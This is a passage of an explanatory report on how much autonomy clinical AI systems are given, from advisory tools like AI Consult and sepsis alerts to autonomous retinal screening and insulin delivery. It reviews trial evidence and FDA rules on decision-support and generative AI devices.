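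However, these trials share a weakness with the review experiments in the previous section, since a written case leaves out what only the clinician would know about the patient. The experimental setup itself therefore makes *b* small. The radiologists in Agarwal's study did better when they had the patient's history, which the AI lacked.

Clinicians had also selected and summarized the findings in the written cases before GPT-4 received them, so Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight. MAI-DxO and g-AMIE gathered more of the information themselves, which weakens this objection, but MAI-DxO gathered it from a program and g-AMIE gathered it in simulated scenarios.

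None of the AI-alone arms tested Act-Autonomously, because the AI submitted its answers to a grader instead of acting on patients. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17% of the very hard cases, but its wrong answers only lost points, and no patient was given drugs for a disease they didn't have. The tests it ordered had estimated prices, but no patient was exposed to their risks, such as bleeding after a biopsy.

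Most of the studies also measured diagnosis rather than treatment. A doctor who knows that a patient has a lung clot must still choose a drug and a dose, and decide with the patient whether the risk of bleeding is acceptable. The one trial here that focused on such decisions found no clear difference between GPT-4 alone and physicians who used it. This result gives little support either for removing the physician or for the idea that physicians improved on GPT-4's answers.

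A hospital can find out at fairly low cost whether its own clinicians improve on its AI. Accepting the AI's answer unchanged gives the same result as using AI alone, so the blind review described in the previous section needs to cover only the overrides. If overrides do more harm than good for some function, the hospital has reason to change how clinicians review it, perhaps by asking them, before they overrule the AI, to state a fact it did not have. If that doesn't help, the hospital has good reason to consider a higher tier for that function, provided it also has evidence that the system is safe when it acts.

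## What happened when systems were deployed at different tiers

Most of the experiments described so far ended when someone gave an answer. Studies of deployed systems can also follow what clinicians did with the answer and how the patient fared, though few measure patients' health well.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes for mistakes during the visit. It can't order a test or prescribe a drug, so it belongs in the Observe-and-Suggest tier.

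The first version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda audited 100 of its responses and found none unsafe, but officers had often ignored correct advice. The second version runs automatically whenever the officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green checkmark means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

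Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. After the launch, Penda found that the tool responded too slowly in busy clinics and cut the average wait to under three seconds.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it.

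During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. This started at 35–40% both in the group that could see the warnings and in the group for which the tool ran invisibly. Many officers who saw the pop-up were apparently acknowledging it and carrying on.

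Penda responded with an active rollout. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers told each officer how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The rollout probably explains much of the improvement, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings in the first month, so the study can't isolate the rollout's effect.

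The same rollout could do harm with a worse tool. An officer who rejects a bad red warning for a good reason gets the same mark as one who ignores a good warning, so the ranking rewards agreement with the AI. Penda had some grounds for trusting the warnings, since the physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended red and 34% of those that ended green. But the tool had found nothing wrong with the treatment in the green visits, so an officer who took the green checkmark as approval would have been mistaken in about a third of them.

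The study's main weakness is that the physicians rated written records. A tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped analyze the data and write the paper. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients gave no answer.

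### The randomized trial that followed

A trial funded by the Gates Foundation then tested whether AI Consult made patients healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

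Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. But the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

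The trial did confirm that the tool improved the records. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often when the officer had AI Consult. The tool cost about four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, though officers prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often as before.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings issued in real care. They rated 92% of the warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered the officer's choice justified in only 28% of cases. Among the reviewed warnings, officers seem to have rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice, although the physicians had read the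 AI's advice, which may have swayed their judgment.

Even with permission to write in the record, AI Consult couldn't resolve some of its red warnings by itself, because they are about information that a person has to collect, such as a temperature that nobody took. In an example from Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri credited AI Consult with helping to catch the defect, which also required someone to listen to the infant's heart.

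The trial may have found less benefit than the 2025 study for several reasons. It added no incentives to use the tool, so it lacked the active rollout that had seemed to matter so much. It also began four days after the earlier study period ended, in the same network of clinics, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult. Officers who used it in the first study had begun to trigger fewer red warnings. The simplest explanation is that most patients in primary care recover within two weeks anyway, so even a real improvement in diagnosis would prevent few failures.

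The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths in the trial to it. By the rule of three, finding no such harms among 4,693 patients is still compatible with a rate of about one serious harm per 1,600 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients.

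### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts are also advisory, but delays in treatment can be dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the standard example of a bad alert. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the 2021 evaluation that gave it a score of 0.63, covered 38,455 hospitalizations. Later research suggested that the model was weak because it had partly learned to detect when a doctor was already worried, so its alerts added little to what doctors mostly suspected already. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model seemed to pick out high-risk patients 87% of the time. That figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data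 from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. It did nearly as well using only data from before clinicians acted on a suspicion of sepsis. But when set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it was right about only 13–26% of the patients it flagged. At one hospital, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within an hour, before the blood count the model needs was available. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

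The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, had better reported results. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, and that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. By contrast, staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the same 2026 commentary.

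The best-known study of TREWS is a prospective cohort study at five hospitals, published by Adams, Henry and colleagues in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in the study. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when no clinician did so in that time.

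This result shows how much an advisory system may depend on the person who receives its advice. However, nobody randomized patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may respond faster on a well-staffed ward, or when a patient obviously has sepsis and is easier to treat. Adjustment can remove only the differences the researchers measured. The commentary calls this study a trial, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

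A small randomized study gives better evidence that the response matters. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomized 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, to usual care or to usual care plus a sepsis alert that also went to a pharmacist. Cheney explains in *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* that the pharmacist read the chart and talked to the doctor. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests and antibiotics. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours with usual care. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of the hospital in the following month, with a median of 24.1 compared with 22.5.

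The alert probably came from the first Epic model, which MetroHealth used until it switched to the second version in 2023. Yasir Tarabichi told Medical Xpress (2021) that recent studies had assessed "how that score worked in isolation", which sounds like a reference to the unfavorable evaluation published that summer. If so, even a weak model was useful once a pharmacist's job included following up on its alerts. The study, with 598 patients at one hospital, is too small to settle this and can't show how much the pharmacist would have achieved without the alert.

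Other studies suggest that alerts help, though most weren't randomized. In a Thai trial described in the same systematic review, alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, links alert systems to 19% lower mortality across 18 studies. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients at three English hospital groups that each introduced a sepsis screening tool. Mortality fell at two of the groups, even after adjustment for existing trends. One of the three tools was on paper, so a hospital can screen for sepsis without AI.

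### Software that decides how many radiologists look

In the Swedish breast-screening program, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, according to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for them.

The AI in MASAI worked at two tiers. It marked findings for radiologists, which is Observe-and-Suggest. It also chose how many radiologists read each mammogram, which is Act-Autonomously because it dropped the second reader without anyone approving that decision for the individual woman. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. This makes MASAI a more cautious version of the sorting that Rajpurkar and Topol proposed.

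A lone radiologist may miss a cancer that a second one would have found, so the trial counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 with ordinary double reading (HealthDay, 2026). This met the trial's standard for being no worse.

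There were roughly 82 interval cancers in the group screened with AI support and 93 in the other group. Chance alone would produce a gap of 11 or more about 40% of the time, so the difference does not show that the AI prevented interval cancers. A press release republished by ecancer nonetheless describes this difference by saying that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

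Other results were clearer. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, as AuntMinnieEurope reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. (That headline is misleading, since the trial found slightly fewer interval cancers with AI.)

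The trial tested the sorting and the marking together, which is its main weakness as evidence about tiers. The marks may have helped radiologists find enough cancers to make up for the missing second reader. If so, a hospital that adopted only the sorting could get worse results. epocrates suggests that "AI-enabled single reading" could replace double reading, but in the trial, two radiologists still read the mammograms with the highest risk scores. The workload figure also doesn't apply to the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

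### Eye exams without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment can usually prevent blindness if the damage is found early, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams, but many don't get them. The retinal exam listed as "autonomous" in the US billing code set can be done in a primary care office. A staff member photographs the eyes, and the software reports either that the patient should see an eye specialist or that they can wait a year for their next test.

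The pivotal trial, published by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues in 2018, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before. The researchers compared the results of the software, then called IDx-DR, with those of an expert reading center, which had more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients. Michael Abràmoff founded IDx, the company that made the software and funded the trial.

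This trial measured accuracy, so it could not show whether patients kept their sight. Two later randomized trials tested what happens when a clinic uses the software.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomized 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI exam during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye doctor with education about why it mattered. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the patients with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye doctor.

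The 100% figure is less surprising given that the patients were already in the building. A clinic could have achieved the same by photographing their eyes and sending the images to a specialist to read the next day. The autonomous reading is faster, so patients hear about a problem before going home, and it takes none of the specialist's time. The trial shows that testing patients where they already are works much better than referral, but it can't show how much of that benefit comes from leaving out the human reader.

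In the other trial, in Bangladesh, Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) randomized 105 clinic days to use the AI diagnosis or not. Specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour on the AI days and 1.14 on the others, an increase of 40%. This is good evidence that the software can let a scarce specialist treat more people. But the trial counted visits, and a clinic could also raise that number by sending home patients who needed care.

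### Normal X-rays and harmless moles

European companies have taken a similar approach to images that are probably normal. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves the rest to radiologists.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested autonomous reporting software on the past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. The software flagged 1,090 of these (99.1%), whereas the hospitals' original reports had identified 72%. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so radiologists would have had only about 8% fewer X-rays to read.

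Despite the software's 99.1% sensitivity, 10 of its 130 normal reports, or about one in 13, would have been for X-rays it should have flagged. Only one of these errors involved a critical finding. The error rate among cleared X-rays is high because most patients in the study had an abnormality. In a healthier population, the same software would clear more X-rays, and a smaller share of its normal reports would be wrong. A hospital should therefore measure this rate on its own patients and not rely on the advertised sensitivity. The study was also retrospective, so no patient was actually sent home because of the software's report.

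DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, analyzes magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. Some National Health Service hospitals let it discharge patients from the urgent skin-cancer pathway without a dermatologist's review when it classifies the lesion as harmless. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended it for conditional use while researchers collect more evidence, including on how well it works for people with darker skin. The main weakness of the evidence is that no randomized trial has followed discharged patients. A missed melanoma may not be discovered for months, and then perhaps at a different clinic.

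### Insulin every five minutes

Automated insulin delivery goes further than any of these systems because the software changes the dose of a drug that can kill if too much is given. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the insulin every few minutes. Patients still enter their meals in most automated insulin systems.

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 and older, to two groups. One group used an automated system, and the other used a sensor and a pump but made their own decisions about insulin. Over six months, the share of time glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other. The adjusted difference was 2.6 hours a day.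 Nobody in either group had severely low blood sugar. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a shortage of insulin, after a problem with the pump's tubing.

The trial was too small to measure rare harms, and its participants were trained to use the equipment and could call staff. Still, it is the clearest case here of patients benefiting because software acted without waiting for approval. A system that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and nobody could approve each one, especially while asleep, when automation helped most.

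### What the autonomous systems have in common

All four systems do a narrow job, and someone can check whether they did it correctly. Each also serves a defined group of patients and has somewhere to send the cases it can't handle.

| System | Task | How to check the answer | Patients | Where difficult cases go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal exam | Detect more than mild diabetic eye disease | Expert reading of detailed images | People with diabetes and no known eye disease | Eye specialist, including when the photographs are poor |
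| ChestLink | Identify normal chest X-rays | Agreement among chest radiologists | Adults having a routine chest X-ray | Radiologist |
| DERM | Identify harmless skin lesions | Biopsy, or a dermatologist's diagnosis | People referred with a suspicious lesion | Dermatologist |
| Automated insulin delivery | Keep glucose within a range | The next sensor readings | People with diabetes who use insulin | The patient, through an alarm, and then their clinic |

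Insulin delivery has the best check, because the system measures the effect of each dose within a few hours and can correct itself. A skin-lesion tool such as DERM may never get feedback on its errors, which is a reason to audit its discharges more closely, even though a single insulin decision can do harm faster.

The advisory systems don't meet some of these conditions. AI Consult deals with almost any complaint a patient brings to a primary care clinic, and the physicians who rated its visits often could not agree on what counted as an error. Sepsis is a narrower task, but experts disagree about when a patient has it. Epic had judged its first model using billing codes, which a researcher on the 2021 evaluation called "imprecise" in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria instead but acknowledge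 that these don't always match a physician's review of the chart. A pass mark for autonomy is difficult to set when evaluators can't agree on the right answer. The Utah pilots have the same problem because there is no expert reading to compare a renewed prescription with.

### What the comparison can show

Autonomous systems have some of the strongest results in this section, but developers and regulators chose easy tasks for the highest tier and left the messy ones to advisory tools. The results therefore don't show that autonomy made the systems work, and comparing the retinal exam with AI Consult mostly compares two tasks.

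A fair test would randomize the same system to different tiers, for the same function and similar patients. No known trial of a clinical AI system has done this. The 2025 Penda study came partway. AI Consult ran invisibly in the control group, so the study in effect compared AI Consult at Observe-and-Suggest with no AI Consult. The insulin trial also came close, because people in its control group saw their glucose readings and chose their own doses. But they did not receive the algorithm's recommendations, so the trial compared an algorithm that acts with no such algorithm. A third group that saw and approved each recommended dose would have shown what letting the algorithm act without approval added.

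The evidence shows that advice often fails to change patients' care. Officers at Penda left a large share of red warnings unresolved until managers intervened. Patients did better when clinicians confirmed TREWS alerts quickly, and MetroHealth got results by assigning a pharmacist to follow up. An Observe-and-Suggest system seems to need a named person who will respond, and a hospital that buys only the software may get very little from it. This partly supports using higher tiers, which remove the wait for a response, but it also supports paying for staff to respond, as with MetroHealth's pharmacist.

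### Errors and delay

The eye trials allow a rough comparison between the harm of a wrong answer and the harm of no answer. Suppose 1,000 patients have eye disease that needs treatment. If all of them take the AI exam, it detects about 872, and if 64% of those see a specialist afterwards, 558 get care. If a clinic refers all 1,000 to a specialist who never misses anything but only 22% go, 220 get care. The less accurate test helps more than twice as many people. (The accuracy figure comes from adults and the attendance figures from young people, so this is only an illustration.)

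On these numbers, referral would be the better choice only where more than 56% of patients kept their appointments. In a town with a free eye clinic nearby, the AI's 128 missed cases might be unacceptable. Whether patients can realistically see a specialist therefore matters as much as the software's accuracy, and a single national rule about tiers would be wrong either for that town or for places where specialists are hard to reach.

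The same kind of calculation gives a different result for sepsis. Suppose the second Epic model ordered antibiotics by itself and this saved 42 minutes, as the MetroHealth alert did. About 10% of patients with sepsis die in the hospital. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, acting 42 minutes sooner would save about three lives for every 1,000 patients whom the model correctly flagged. But the model would also order antibiotics for between 3,000 and 7,000 patients without sepsis. If the drugs caused a fatal reaction or infection in more than about one in 1,000 of them, autonomy would kill more people than it saved. At the hospitals where the model was less accurate, the limit would be closer to one in 2,300.

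A hospital could take a middle course by letting the model order a blood test by itself and having a pharmacist or doctor decide on the antibiotics once the result is back. A blood test after a false alarm does little harm, and this approach would remove some of the delay without giving thousands of people drugs they don't need.

Lack of access is the strongest reason to let AI do more than advise, but it is easy to overstate. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in OECD countries. They also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system. Their care was not good enough, so a tool that improves a clinical officer's decisions could help them as much as one that replaces the officer, provided the officer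 acts on its recommendations. An advisory tool cannot help the other 40%, who never reached a clinician.

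## Where medical device and practice law draw the line

Companies that sell clinical software in the United States have a strong legal reason to keep it advisory. Congress has exempted some software from device regulation if it makes recommendations to a clinician who can check the reasons for them. A company whose product qualifies can sell it without seeking the FDA's permission or showing the agency evidence that it works. Software that treats patients by itself does not qualify.

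### Four criteria for staying outside device law

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
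2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

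Under the criterion about images and signals, a lot of purely advisory software counts as a device. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but frequent readings from a glucose sensor are a pattern, so software that interprets them is a device. All software that interprets scans is also a device, even if a radiologist makes every decision.

The criterion about recommendations excludes software that advises patients or their caregivers. The FDA also interprets it as excluding software meant to "replace or direct" a professional's judgment.

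The independent-review criterion is the closest that device law comes to the argument for Observe-and-Suggest. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and, in plain language, how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and identify any missing information. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA bases this position partly on automation bias, which it expects to get worse when people have to act quickly.

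Software therefore usually has to be advisory to qualify for the exemption, but not all advisory software qualifies. The exemption also doesn't match the Observe-and-Suggest tier exactly. The FDA's examples of exempt software include sets of orders for a clinician to choose from, which come close to Act-with-Confirmation.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that under the January guidance, a single recommendation still fails the third criterion for exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. The company can sell the software as if it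 were exempt, though the FDA could later withdraw the policy.

Under the old approach, when only one drug made sense for a patient, companies had an incentive to list it with two worse ones, because that let them avoid regulation. The longer list would give the doctor more to read without obviously protecting the patient.

The FDA also became more lenient about risk scores and asked for less detailed explanations of how software works, without seeking public comment on either change. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the agency had been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also asked whether it was now putting innovation ahead of patient safety, since a poorly validated risk score can harm patients. The FDA lists the guidance as final, but it is not legally binding.

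### An antibiotic and an alarm

One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. It uses ordinary medical information and advises a professional. Recommending a single option would normally make the software a device, but under the FDA's enforcement discretion, the company can sell it without FDA review if the doctor can see the reasons for the recommendation and has time to consider them. If the software also analyzed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would be a device that the FDA intends to regulate.

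For many infections, several antibiotics would be reasonable. The FDA therefore seems to apply "only one option is clinically appropriate" rather loosely in its own example, and companies may do the same.

Another example is software that uses patient information to detect sepsis and sound an alarm. This software is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The description seems to fit the Epic sepsis models, which only alert staff.

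The antibiotic tool and the sepsis alarm are both on the Observe-and-Suggest tier and leave the decision to a clinician, but the law treats them differently because of how much time the clinician has. This distinction is sensible, but the FDA has not said where the cutoff is. It will not enforce the rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of "future cardiovascular events" or the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, but it will if the estimate of cardiovascular risk covers the next 24 hours. A company whose software predicts heart attacks over the next two weeks has to guess whether the FDA will enforce the rules against it.

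None of the software in this table acts by itself, yet the FDA would regulate three of the five examples.

| Software | Who gets the output | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment options for heart failure, based on guidelines | Clinician | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis | Meets all four criteria |
| One recommended antibiotic | Clinician | Does not intend to enforce device rules | Only one appropriate option |
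| Sepsis alarm | Clinician | Device | Urgent decision |
| Possible diagnoses based on an image | Clinician | Device | Analyzes an image |
| Insulin dose before a meal | Patient | Device | User is not a professional, and the decision is urgent |

### Can a clinician review a language model's reasons?

A language model can explain any recommendation fluently, but the explanation may not give a clinician what the law requires. The "basis" of a recommendation could mean the facts and evidence that support it, or the process that produced it. A clinician can often check the facts and evidence, but checking the process is much harder because the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its answer.

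Suppose a model recommends a lower dose of metformin, shows the patient's latest kidney test and links to the relevant passage of the drug's label. The doctor can check both in a minute, so how the model arrived at the recommendation hardly matters. Now suppose the model reads ten years of notes and suggests a rare autoimmune disease because of a dozen scattered remarks. The doctor can check the remarks it quotes, but would have to read all the notes to find out whether it missed others that point to a different disease, and the model was supposed to save the doctor that work.

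The FDA also expects clinicians to be able to judge how well a developer tested the software. One of its examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The tool is a device because the clinician cannot tell what information it took from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A product built on another company's language model could easily count as a device for the same reason. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the product's developer may know little about how the underlying model was trained or when it will change.

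Some uses of language models should therefore qualify, such as matching a patient's record to a published guideline, but others probably should not. The same chatbot may be used in both ways, since a doctor can ask it about long-term cholesterol treatment and then about a patient who has just collapsed. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive said most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

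A more basic weakness in the law is that the test is whether the developer intends the software to enable review, not whether clinicians review its output. A company could satisfy it with links that nobody opens. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that even when clinicians do look, explanations do little to stop them from following bad advice. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, which could include the planted errors suggested earlier for hospitals.

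### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. It covers only software that is already a device, so it leaves the exemption for decision support unchanged.

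The paper sorts software functions along two axes. One is the activity, meaning how independently the function acts:

- Non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
- Action-directing information, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
- Taking action under a clinician's supervision.
- Taking action fully autonomously.

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice about whether chest pain needs an emergency visit ranks high even though it is only information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

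The activity axis splits Observe-and-Suggest in two, as Liu and Liu do with A0 (inform) and A1 (advise). But "supervision" is vague enough to cover Plan-and-Propose, Act-with-Confirmation and perhaps even a veto window.

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render explains that an output can become more directive by becoming more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make it less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and drift toward instructions. This approach is more realistic than a yes-or-no test, but it makes it harder for a company to know how its product will be classified.

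The FDA also asks whether patients and generalists face more risk than specialists because they are less able to notice a wrong output. It considers both errors that send too few people to the emergency room, which delay care, and errors that send too many, which waste care and make people trust the tool less.

The consequence axis corresponds roughly to *G*, the harm from wrongly granting autonomy, in the formula from the case for the default. Neither axis measures *W*, what patients lose if the device is unavailable, so an autonomous device would get the same position on the grid in a town with many specialists as in a town with no doctor.

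Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper borrows ideas from the decision-support exemption, including whether the user knows enough to evaluate the output independently. But software either qualifies for the exemption or does not, whereas the grid would let the FDA ask for more evidence as risk rises.

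### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA says the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for it to test a generative model the way it tests ordinary software (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Testing doctors raises the same problem, since no exam covers every patient they might meet. The paper therefore describes a competency-based evaluation that draws on the proposals to license clinical AI but would work within device regulation.

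The first part is benchmarking, which would test the finished product rather than the language model inside it. Innolitics lists ten elements, including whether the device recognizes emergencies, signals uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and answers reworded questions consistently. Tests for agents would also cover whether the device stops for a human before an irreversible action.

The second part is clinical confirmation, which could take five forms. From least to most rigorous, they are:

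1. Running the device on past patients' data.
2. Shadow deployment in a working clinic.
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. A prospective study, which might be a randomized trial.

Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but not every device would need a prospective study. The developer would set the pass marks in advance, which the Doctronic agreement in Utah did not do. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The median clinician is probably the easier standard to meet, and closer to the comparison with ordinary care that PHTI's workshop favored.

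The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, strongly supports this because studies before launch are expensive and test only one version of the software. Monitoring can also collect the thousands of cases needed to detect a rare harm. But the device is already affecting patients during monitoring, so the trade seems reasonable for software that recommends a rash cream and hard to justify for software that recommends a clot-dissolving drug. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

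Lenz also thinks "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. If so, the paper's proposal is less radical than the comparison with doctors implies, which may make it easier to adopt under existing law.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

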